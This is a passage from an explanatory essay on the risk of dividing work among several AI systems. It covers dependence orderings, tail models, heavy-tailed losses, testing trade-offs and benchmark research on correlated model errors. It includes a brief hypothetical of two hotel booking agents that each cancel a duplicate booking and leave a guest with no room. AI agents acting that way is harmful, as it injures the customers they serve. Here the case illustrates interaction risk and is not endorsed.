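When the losses are comonotonic, the separate deductibles can always be chosen so that all the systems pass them together. No system's loss is then below its deductible while another's is above, so the two arrangements pay the same in every period. The expected payment on separate policies depends only on each system's own distribution, so it does not change with the dependence between systems. The comonotonic total therefore has the largest possible expected excess over *d*. This holds for every *d*,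 which is the threshold test for dominance.

The proof also holds when the systems have different failure rates. If one system fails in 1% of periods and another in 2%, the worst case is that the second fails whenever the first does.

Kaas and colleagues warn that the value-at-risk of the total equals the sum of the separate figures when losses are comonotonic, but can exceed that sum when losses are less dependent. In the 100-unit example, each half-share has a value-at-risk of 0 at the 1% level, so the sum is 0, yet the mix with independent failures has a value-at-risk of 50.

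### What counts as more dependence

When losses are neither independent nor identical, a company needs a way to compare how dependent two sets of systems are. It could use correlation, or a stricter comparison based on supermodular functions. A function that assigns a harm to each combination of losses is supermodular if an increase in one loss adds at least as much harm when the other losses are higher. One set of systems is more dependent than another in the supermodular sense if its expected harm is at least as large for every such function. Each system must have the same loss distribution as its counterpart in the other set, since otherwise the comparison would mix up dependence with reliability.

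Any convex function of the total loss is a supermodular function of the separate losses. Greater dependence in the supermodular order therefore makes the total riskier for anyone who dislikes risk. Bäuerle and Müller credit this result to a 1997 paper by Müller.

*The Supermodular Stochastic Ordering* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2013) breaks such changes down into small steps. Each step picks two of the quantities and makes it more likely that both are high or both are low, and less likely that one is high and the other low, without changing either quantity's own distribution. In the 100-unit example, one such step raises the chance that both systems fail and the chance that neither fails by 0.1 percentage points each, and lowers the chance that only the first fails and the chance that only the second fails by 0.1 points each. This moves 0.2 points of probability away from a total loss of 50,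 half to a loss of 0 and half to a loss of 100. That is a mean-preserving spread, so the step makes the total loss slightly riskier.

With two equally reliable systems that either work or fail, every change in dependence is a step of this kind, forwards or backwards, so correlation alone is enough to rank all the possible mixes. Mixes of three or more systems are harder to rank.

Côté and Wang (2026), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, found that well-known textbooks had overstated a result. The books say that comonotonic losses give the highest expected value of every supermodular function for which the expected values are finite. A counterexample using a function that grows without limit shows that this can be false for three or more losses. The result about totals still holds, and the problem can't arise when each system has only finitely many possible losses,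 as in the examples here.

Bäuerle and Müller apply the ordering to risks that fall into groups. In their model, each risk depends on a factor common to all risks, a factor common to its group, such as a hurricane that threatens all the houses in one region, and a factor of its own. They prove that the total becomes riskier as the groups become larger or more unequal.

For AI systems, the groups could be base models. Suppose ten systems do 10 units of work each, systems that share a base model fail together, and each base model fails in 1% of periods, independently of the others.

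| Systems on each base model | Number of base models | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 10 | 14.4 |
| 2 each | 5 | 22.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 50.5 |
| 9 and 1 | 2 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

Two of these mixes have two base models each, but the one that puts nine systems on the same base model has nearly twice the expected shortfall of the other. Counting base models is better than counting systems, but it leaves out how much of the work depends on each model.

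Some groupings have no ranking because the better one depends on how large a loss someone can absorb. For example, ten systems could be split evenly between two base models, or spread over five, with six systems on one and one on each of the others. Someone who can absorb a loss of 10 prefers five base models, where the expected excess over 10 is 0.51, against 0.80 with two. Someone who can absorb a loss of 50 prefers two, where the expected excess over 50 is 0.005, against 0.104 with five. In Bäuerle and Müller's calculations, too, the order of two groupings that their theorem could not compare changed as the insurer's deductible rose.

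They also found that if an insurer assumes independence when the risks are in fact identical, its error grows without limit as the number of risks increases, for any deductible above the average loss. In the 100-unit example, the expected excess over 50 is 0.5 if the systems are identical. Assuming independence understates it by a factor of 100 with two systems and about 245 million with ten. The error is therefore largest in large mixes, which look safest under that assumption.

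### The same correlation with different tails

Suppose ten systems do 10 units of work each, every system fails in 1% of periods, and the failures of every pair have a correlation of 0.1. These figures determine the mean loss (1), the variance (18.81) and the effective number of systems (5.26), but they barely constrain how often all ten fail together.

In a common-shock model, one event, such as the loss of a shared data centre, makes all ten systems fail at once. For the rates to match, the shock must strike in one period in 991, and in the other periods each system must fail independently with probability 0.9%. All ten fail together about once in 1,000 periods, nearly always because of the shock.

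In a beta-binomial model, conditions vary from period to period and no single event stops everything. Each period has its own failure probability, perhaps because the inputs are harder in some weeks than in others, and the systems fail independently given that probability. The failure probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2006), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, derive the model from a strong symmetry assumption about how the correlation between systems changes once some of them have failed. To match the two rates, the distribution's parameters must be 0.09 and 8.91. The probability that all ten fail is then a product of ten fractions:

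(0.09/9) × (1.09/10) × (2.09/11) × … × (9.09/18) ≈ 0.00000026

That is about once in 3.8 million periods. Each fraction is the chance that one more system fails, given that all the earlier ones have. If one system has failed, the chance that a specific second system has also failed is 10.9% in any model with these rates. If two have failed, the chance that a specific third has too is 19% in the beta-binomial model and 93% in the common-shock model, where two simultaneous failures almost always mean that the shock has occurred.

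A third pattern is less natural but fits the figures equally well. In 4.905% of periods exactly two systems fail, with the pair chosen at random. In 0.19% exactly one fails, and in the rest none do. The failures of every pair have a correlation of 0.1, and the company never loses more than 20 units.

| Arrangement | Some loss | All the work lost | Expected shortfall, worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
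|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | 1% | 1 in 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten systems, independent | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10.9 | 14.4 | 21.2 |
| Ten systems, common shock | 8.7% | 1 in 991 | 12.5 | 22.6 | 100 |
| Ten systems, beta-binomial | 6.8% | 1 in 3.8 million | 16.4 | 31.2 | 52.6 |
| Ten systems, never more than two failures | 5.1% | Never | 19.8 | 20 | 20 |

All four mixes dominate the single system, as the theorem implies. The ranking of the three correlated mixes depends on how much of the tail is measured. The common-shock mix has the lowest expected shortfall of the three over the worst 5% of periods but the highest over the worst 0.1%, where it does no better than the single system. Total failure is still about ten times rarer with the common-shock mix than with the single system.

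This reversal must occur whenever two mixes have the same mean and variance but different distributions. When losses start at 0, the average squared loss is twice the area under the curve of expected excess, by the formula that links expected cost to thresholds. If two mixes had the same mean, and one had a smaller expected excess at some thresholds and a larger one at none, it would also have a smaller variance. Mixes with equal means and variances but different distributions must therefore have curves that cross, so neither strictly dominates the other. Cheung, Dhaene and colleagues (2013), in *Ordered random vectors and equality in distribution*, prove a general version in which any smooth, strictly convex cost with a finite expected value can replace the square. Meyer and Strulovici prove a counterpart for dependence. If two sets of systems have equal covariances, neither is more dependent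 than the other in the supermodular sense unless their joint distributions are the same.

Credit analysts face the same problem with borrowers who may default together. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) examines the role of the mixing distribution, which describes how the default probability varies with shared conditions. The common-shock and beta-binomial models differ only in this distribution. In the common-shock model, the failure probability is 0.9% in almost every period and 100% in one period in 991. In the beta-binomial model, it takes a continuous range of values. Both distributions have a mean of 1% and a variance of 0.00099, which gives the same floor of 100² × 0.00099 = 9.9 = *ρσ*². Correlation sets the height of this floor, but it does not determine the upper tail of the mixing distribution, on which the chance of losing nearly everything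 depends.

*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) describes every joint model in which the borrowers are exchangeable, then measures how much value-at-risk and expected shortfall vary among them. A company that knows only the failure rate and pairwise correlation of the ten AI systems can't tell whether the most it could lose in one period is 20 units or all 100.

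## When does spreading the work increase the risk?

Spreading work across several AI systems is at least as safe as using one, however correlated their failures are, if four conditions hold: the systems have the same distribution of losses, each system's harm is proportional to its share of the work, the average loss is finite, and using several systems instead of one doesn't change the systems themselves. In practice, any of these conditions can fail, and the effect of correlation depends on which one does.

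### Systems of unequal quality

Suppose a company uses a system that fails in 1% of periods, and adds a second that fails in 2%, independently of the first. If it splits the work equally, both fail in 0.02% of periods and exactly one fails in 2.96%. The expected shortfall in the worst 1% of periods drops from 100 units to 51, but the average loss rises from 1 unit to 1.5, so neither arrangement is better on both measures. The choice depends on how large a loss the company can absorb without harm. The expected loss beyond that amount is equal for the two arrangements when the company can absorb about 25 units. A company that can absorb only 10 prefers the first system alone, and one that can absorb 40 prefers the mix.

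The company can also give the weaker system less work. Up to an equal split, each 10 units of work moved to the weaker system raises the average loss by 0.1 and lowers the expected shortfall by 9.8. A company that mainly fears losing everything might accept the higher average loss.

Correlation makes the trade worse. In the extreme case, the weaker system fails whenever the better one does, and also fails alone in another 1% of periods. The mix then loses 100 units whenever the better system alone would have, and loses 50 units in another 1% of periods. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore use the better system alone. The correlation in this case is only 0.70, the highest possible for two systems with these failure rates. A smaller version of the same base model might come close to this pattern if it had all the larger version's faults and some of its own.

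This assumes the company knows which system is better. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes roughly 2,300 periods of records for each system, or more than six years if a period is a day. Without such records, the company can only compare the mix with picking one system at random, where each system's chance of being picked equals its share of the work in the mix. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) shows that the mix dominates such a random pick even when the independent risks are unequal, provided that their averages are finite. In the example, a random pick has a 1.5% chance of losing 100 units in any period. Its average loss is 1.5 units, the same as the mix's, but its expected shortfall is 100 units, compared with 51 for the mix.

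### When one failure is enough

Some harms do not depend on how much work the failing system was doing. Suppose a drug company splits its work equally among five AI systems and gives each one the same secret formula as background. Each system leaks it in 1% of periods, independently of the others, and a single leak reveals the whole formula to competitors. The chance of a leak in a given period is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single system.

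If five systems hold the same secret, even people who enjoy risk should prefer using just one, because a leak does the same harm either way and is less likely with one system. No correlation can reverse this, since the chance that at least one of the five leaks is never lower than the chance that a particular one does. Correlation does narrow the gap. The chance of a leak is 3.0% if a common shock gives every pair a correlation of 0.5, and 1% if the failures are identical. Joint failures are the main danger when losses add up, but here a second leak adds no harm because it reveals nothing new.

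Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen are a secret of this kind, as is a password that opens the whole network. Permission to delete a database that every system shares poses the same problem. The risk depends on what each system can access, which the company can sometimes change. If each system sees only its own customers' records, a leak from one system exposes a fifth of the records. The harm then shrinks with the system's share, so the theorem applies again.

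The 4.9% figure also assumes that a system is just as likely to fail when it does less work. That is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker can find or a faulty update from the provider, but not for a leak that any single complaint might set off by accident. In that case, a hundred complaints carry a hundred small chances of a leak however the company divides them, so splitting the work doesn't change the chance of a leak.

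Some harms fall between these and proportional ones, occurring only when losses reach a certain level. Suppose a clinic uses AI to file 100 records a day. Its staff can correct up to 30 mistakes by hand. If there are more, the clinic has to close for the day, which does the same harm whether there are 31 mistakes or 100.

| Equal, independent systems | Loss when one fails | Chance of losing more than 30 units |
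|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 50 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 2.97% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.059% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.098% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0002% |

Adding a second and a third system makes the clinic more likely to close. With a fourth, closure is one-seventeenth as likely as with one system, because the clinic now closes only if two fail together. A fifth raises the chance slightly because it adds more pairs that could fail.

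The theorem's conclusion still holds when harm grows faster than the loss. If the clinic's staff become slower and more error-prone as mistakes pile up, harm is a convex function of the number of mistakes, and the mix is at least as good as the single system.

A single system can be the better choice when harm grows more slowly than the loss, as it sometimes does under bankruptcy law. A company with 40 units of capital loses 40 whether its AI causes a loss of 50 or of 100, because it can't pay more than it has. Its expected cost per period is 0.4 units with one system and 0.8 with two independent systems. Customers and creditors bear the rest, which falls from 0.6 units with one system to 0.2 with two, so they are better off with two even though the company is not. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) mentions limited liability as one reason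 an investor might behave like a risk-lover towards very large losses and refuse to diversify.

### Losses with an infinite average

Insurers often describe disasters with Pareto distributions, in which larger losses become rarer only slowly. In the simplest version, the smallest loss is 1 and the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is 1/*x*^*α*, where *α* is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. If *α* = 1, a loss has a 1% chance of exceeding 100 and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1,000. Losses between 100 and 1,000 add about 2.3 to the average, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. It is also infinite for every index below 1.

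The usual proof that mixing helps compares expected harms. With these losses, both expected harms are infinite for anyone whose cost curve is convex and keeps rising, so the comparison can't rank them. Expected shortfall has the same problem. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that it can be infinite, while value-at-risk never is. They suggest comparing the two losses level by level and adding up the differences, which can give a ranking even when each total is infinite.

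In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen and colleagues prove that a mix of independent, identically distributed Pareto losses with infinite mean is more likely than a single such loss to exceed any given threshold above the minimum. If losses from AI systems follow this pattern, anyone who prefers less loss, and whose preferences can rank such losses at all, would prefer to give all the work to one system. Spreading the work makes each loss smaller, because each system does only part of it, but it also makes losses more frequent, because more systems can suffer them, and with tails this heavy the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size.

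Two losses with *α* = 1 and equal shares show why. The average of the two exceeds 100 when their sum exceeds 200. Each loss is at least 1, so one loss above 199 is enough. Such a loss is only about half as likely as a loss above 100, but there are two chances of it, and at least one occurs in 1.0025% of cases. Two middling losses, such as 90 and 120, can also add up to more than 200, which raises the total to 1.026%. A single loss exceeds 100 in 1% of cases. For any threshold *x* of at least 1,

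P(average of two > *x*) = 1/*x* + ln(2*x* − 1) / (2*x*²)

The first term is the single loss's chance. The second is the penalty for mixing, and it is positive at every threshold above 1.

The penalty at 100 is tiny because *α* = 1 is the borderline case. If *α* = 0.5, a loss above 200 is 71% as likely as a loss above 100. Since either system could have such a loss, the mix is about 1.4 times as likely as the single system to exceed a high threshold. If *α* = 2, a loss above 200 is a quarter as likely as a loss above 100, and the mix is about half as likely as the single system to exceed a high threshold. For *n* equal shares, the mix is about *n*^(1 − *α*) times as likely as one system to exceed a very high threshold. Chen and Wang cite estimates between 0.6 and 0.7 for the tail index of losses from cyber incidents. An equal mix of ten independent systems with such losses would exceed a very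 high threshold 2.0 to 2.5 times as often as one system. Those estimates cover cyber incidents in general, so AI failures may have lighter or heavier tails.

AI systems cause no loss in most periods, but a Pareto loss is never zero. Chen and colleagues therefore model each loss as triggered by a rare event. The penalty for spreading the work remains no matter how these events depend on one another, provided that the sizes of the losses are independent of the events and of one another. For example, using two systems that always fail together would still carry a penalty if the amount of damage from each were independent.

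### How far the penalty reaches

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that, for independent Pareto losses with the same index of 1 or less, a more even split is more likely than a less even one to exceed any threshold. Three equal shares are therefore worse than two, and four are worse than three. They also give an exception outside the Pareto family, the St. Petersburg lottery, in which a player wins 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. If these amounts are losses, an equal split between two lotteries is worse than taking one, but a three-way split is not worse at every threshold. The average of three lotteries reaches 8 in only 23.8% of cases, compared with 25% for a single lottery.

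A heavy tail alone is therefore not enough to make spreading the work riskier. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, reach the same conclusion by changing the middle of a distribution but not its extreme tail, which can remove the penalty for some mixes. They also construct a process of randomly arriving losses for which mixing is worse at every threshold only over sufficiently long periods. A company could therefore reach different answers depending on whether it compared arrangements by daily or yearly losses.

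The losses don't need to be independent either. Chen, Hu and colleagues find the same penalty for one model in which a common shock makes the losses positively dependent. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, extend this to a wide class of models in which each loss is a shared factor multiplied by the system's own factor. Suppose the shared factor is Pareto with *α* = 1, and one of two systems has an own factor of 20 and the other 180, with each equally likely to have the larger factor. A system with a factor of 180 always loses more than 100, and one with a factor of 20 does so with a 20% chance, so a single system exceeds 100 in 60% of cases. An equal mix has an average factor of 100, so it always exceeds 100. A factor of 100 is enough to make a single system always exceed 100, so the extra 80 doesn't raise its chance, but in the mix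 it makes up for the other system's small factor.

Miao and colleagues warn that the penalty may not hold for all forms of positive dependence. According to Chen and Wang, in some widely used models, stronger dependence makes very large total losses less likely when the individual losses have infinite means, but more likely when the means are finite. Similarly, in the secret formula example, correlated leaks were safer than independent ones.

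Vincent's "one-basket theorem" helps to explain the resemblance. If a system given half the work is still at least half as likely to exceed any given loss threshold, splitting the work between two such systems doesn't reduce each one's chance enough to make up for adding the second. More generally, if every independent risk in a mix meets this condition for the relevant shares, the mix is more likely to exceed any threshold than one risk drawn at random, even if the risks differ. Vincent also proves that every mix of independent risks is at least as likely as the random draw to exceed sufficiently small thresholds. In the 100-unit example, for instance, the mix is more likely than a single system to lose something. This effect stops at some threshold when losses have finite means, but holds at every threshold under the one-basket theorem.

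### Real losses have a ceiling

No actual loss is unlimited, and any loss with a ceiling has a finite average. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain that if the ceiling is far above anything yet observed, the records look just like those of a loss with no ceiling, and a standard estimate of the tail index may come out below 1. Their example is war, which has an extremely heavy tail but can't kill more people than there are in the world.

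If losses have a ceiling, the theorem applies again, but the mix can still be more likely than a single system to exceed many thresholds. The table shows Pareto losses with *α* = 1 and a ceiling of 1,000 on the loss that each system would cause if it did all the work.

| | Single system | Two independent systems, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 1% | 1.026% |
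| Chance of exceeding 600 | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| Value-at-risk, 1% level | 100 | 102.6 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 330 | 264 |

When the threshold is below half the ceiling on losses, one very bad failure can still push the mix over it, so spreading the work still increases the risk. Above about half, both systems have to do badly at once, so the mix is far safer. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for two mixes with a ceiling on each loss. Over a wide range of thresholds, the more even mix is at least as likely as the other to exceed them.

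Ibragimov and Walden studied heavy-tailed risks that can bring gains as well as losses. They found that how high the ceiling on losses must be before spreading raises value-at-risk depends on the number of risks and the weight of their tails. If ten systems share the work equally, one system alone can push the total loss past a threshold only if it could lose roughly ten times that threshold when doing all the work. Under a fixed ceiling, spreading may therefore raise value-at-risk with a few systems and lower it with many, as the clinic's risk rose with the second and third systems and fell with the fourth. They acknowledge that investors who are risk-averse across all outcomes should still diversify when losses have a ceiling, but defend the model without a ceiling as an approximation for markets with few risks and very large possible losses.

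Chen and Wang add that infinite-mean models often fit the records better than models with a ceiling on losses, and that a ceiling chosen for convenience can give misleading results. This is a good reason to distrust an average loss calculated from a few years of incidents, but a weaker reason to use only one AI system. The penalty for spreading the work matters mainly to a company that cares about one threshold, such as bankruptcy, and could suffer losses many times larger than that. For people who care about how far losses go beyond the threshold, a ceiling restores the case for using several systems.

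### The case for one well-tested system

The theorem compares a mix with a single system of the same quality as its members. But a company with a fixed budget could instead improve its first system with the money and attention that a second would take.

Suppose a system's failure rate is inversely proportional to the testing it receives. If the company puts all its testing effort into one system, that system fails 1% of the time; if it divides the effort equally between two, each fails 2% of the time. If the two fail independently, splitting the work equally between them gives an average loss of 2 units and an expected shortfall of 52 in the worst 1% of periods. The single well-tested system has an average loss of 1 and an expected shortfall of 100, so neither option is better on both measures. With a correlation of 0.5, however, the two half-tested systems fail together in 1.02% of periods,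 and exactly one fails in another 1.96%. Splitting the work then makes both a total loss and a loss of any size more likely than using the well-tested system does, so the well-tested system is the better choice for anyone who prefers less loss.

Besides testing before launch, each system needs its own connection to the company's records, its own passwords and logs, and new checks whenever the provider changes the model. If each connection reaches the whole customer database, adding a second gives intruders another way to get at all of it. Rare faults also take longer to appear when the work is split. A fault triggered by one complaint in 10,000 appears after about 100 days, on average, in a system that answers 100 complaints a day, but after about 200 days in one that answers 50. Staff who supervise two systems see fewer of each one's mistakes and learn more slowly how it tends to behave.

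Two systems can also cause failures that neither would cause alone. Suppose a hotel divides its bookings between two AI agents, and a guest has booked the same night twice by mistake. Each agent notices the duplicate and cancels the booking in its own half of the records, so the guest arrives to find no room. Each agent followed a sensible rule, and tests of either one alone would probably have missed the problem. The number of pairs that could interact this way grows from 1 with two systems to 10 with five and 45 with ten.

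Dividing the testing between systems matters less when the returns to testing diminish quickly. If the second half of the effort lowers a system's failure rate only from 1.1% to 1%, two half-tested systems with a correlation of 0.5 have an average loss of 1.1 and an expected shortfall of 78. A cautious company might well prefer them to one fully tested system, which has an average loss of 1 and an expected shortfall of 100. The company can also run many of the same test cases on both systems, so the second takes less effort to test. The work on connections and interactions is harder to reduce, because each new system needs its own connections and may interact with every existing system.

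The main objection to relying on one system is that it leaves a company without a backup. The examples so far assume that a failed system always works again the next day, but a provider may withdraw a model, or a company may have to shut its system down for weeks while it investigates a break-in. A company with no alternative must then choose, connect and test a replacement while the work waits. If it already divides its work, it can move everything to the system that still runs. It may also notice trouble sooner, because a jump in complaints from only half of its customers points to the system that serves them.

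If a company keeps a second system only as a backup, passwords may expire and connections may break without anyone noticing until the system is needed. Giving it perhaps a tenth of the work would keep it in use while leaving most of the work with the better-tested system. The company would still have to secure both systems, and handling a tenth of the work would not prove that the second system could handle all of it.

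When outages last longer, the benefit of a second system can outweigh the harm from dividing the testing. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 50 units if the other system can take over the next day, but 100 units a day for 20 days if no working system is left. A single well-tested system that fails on 1% of days then loses an average of about 20 units per day. Two half-tested systems that each fail on 2% of days lose about 2.8 if their failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they lose about 21.4, slightly more than the single system, because when one fails there is a 51% chance that the other has failed too.

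## How often do today's AI systems fail on the same cases?

The examples so far have assumed a value for the correlation between systems. To estimate the real value, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. A benchmark score gives only the fraction of questions a model got right, so checking whether two models fail on the same questions requires records of which ones each model got wrong.

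### Agreeing on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 350 models using records from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, runs the first, which covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Almost every pair was above the random figure. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got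 wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were both more accurate. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 13.5 percentage points more agreement on HELM and 5 points more on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

The 60% figure is calculated only from questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often they fail together. Two systems that fail together on one case in a thousand, always with the same wrong answer, would score 100%. Two that fail together on every fifth case, always with different wrong answers, would score 0%, but a company that divided its work between them would be far worse off than with the first pair. Agreement on the wrong answer matters more to anyone who uses a majority vote or takes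 agreement as a sign that an answer is right.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors by the human raters may explain part of this correlation. If a person rates a good candidate too low, every model that rates the candidate correctly appears to make the same mistake.

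### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Both are right on 60 questions, exactly one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 20. They fail together on 20% of questions, compared with 9% if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures is (0.20 − 0.09) / (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.52.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

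CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. In the example, two independent models would both be right on 49% of questions. They would both be wrong on 9% and choose the same one of the three wrong options in a third of those cases, which adds 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%. If the two models chose the same wrong option on 12 of the 20 questions that both got wrong, their observed agreement is 72% and CAPA is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

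This version counts only each model's chosen answer. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two options count as similar even if their chosen answers differ.

CAPA extends an older measure, error consistency, which treats any two wrong answers as agreement. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation between their failures, which is the quantity that the formulas for mixes need. CAPA can differ a lot from it:

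| Same wrong option, out of 20 joint failures | Rate of joint failure | Correlation between failures | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Dividing work between the two models would be equally risky in all three rows, so a CAPA of 0.42 can't be used as a correlation of 0.42 when calculating the tail risk of a mix of models.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two benchmarks of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers, so that models copied or adapted from one another would not distort the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

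### When there are only two possible answers

If a question has only two possible answers, two models that both get it wrong must give the same wrong answer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models from five families judge claims as true or false, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer.

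The two models in a pair both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers, but only 9.1% according to the probes. The correlation between errors was similar, at 0.25 for written answers and 0.28 for probes, so shared errors fell because the probes made fewer errors overall rather than because their errors were more independent.

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not consistently reduce joint errors. With one kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, while joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that error rates matter more than family when choosing a second model.

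That conclusion depends on errors being common. If two systems each fail on 20% of cases, they would fail together on 4% even if independent, and a correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers joint failure to 8.2%, about a sixth less. If each fails on only 1% of cases, nearly all joint failure comes from correlation, and the same reduction in correlation lowers joint failure from 0.37% to 0.27%, more than a quarter less.

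Shared errors also appear when the answer is a number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. Across all 105 pairs of models, the two models' average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.83. A few questions with very large answers inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67.

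### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

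For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. They note in the current version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. Two metaphors about time are bound to have more in common than answers to unrelated requests, such as a metaphor and a description of a phone case.

For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river.

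This shows that models from different companies share some habits, and a shared habit could lead to joint failures if it were harmful. It doesn't measure failure, though, since comparing time to a river is not a mistake.

### Some cases are hard for every system

Even AI systems developed independently could tend to fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others, just as students who have never met tend to fail the same exam questions. Software engineers worked out the consequences in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, and they needed to know how often those versions would fail together.

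Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*, which is a measure of how hard that input is. If two programs are picked independently at random, the chance that a given one fails on *x* is *θ*(*x*), and the chance that both do is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

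P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The second equality rearranges the definition of variance. The first term on the right is the square of the average failure rate, which is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, even programs written by teams that never spoke to each other will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

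Suppose that every AI system fails half the time on 2% of cases and never fails on the rest. Each system then has a failure rate of 1%. Two systems both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, which is 0.5% of all cases. This 0.5% is the sum of the squared failure rate (0.01%) and the variance of difficulty across cases (0.49%). Joint failure is 50 times as common as it would be if the systems' failures were independent, even though neither system influences the other.

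How concentrated the difficulty is makes an enormous difference, even if the overall failure rate stays at 1%:

| Share of cases that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard case | Two systems both fail | Ten systems all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1 in 51,200 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The distribution of *θ* has the same role as the mixing distribution in the credit-risk models, except that difficulty varies between cases instead of conditions varying between periods.

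Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. With difficulty *θ*_A for the first method and *θ*_B for the second, the same reasoning gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A*θ*_B] = E[*θ*_A] E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

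The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. If the two difficulties have equal variances, the covariance can't exceed that variance, so using two equally reliable methods is at least as good as using one of them twice. Suppose each method fails half the time on 2% of cases, as before. If the methods have the same hard cases, joint failure is 0.5%. If they share half their hard cases, it is 0.25%, and if they share none, it is zero, which is lower than it would be if the failures were independent.

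If a company buys AI systems from two developers, the systems' failures are usually correlated, but not perfectly, because the developers' training data overlap while their methods differ in some respects.

### What remains after allowing for difficulty

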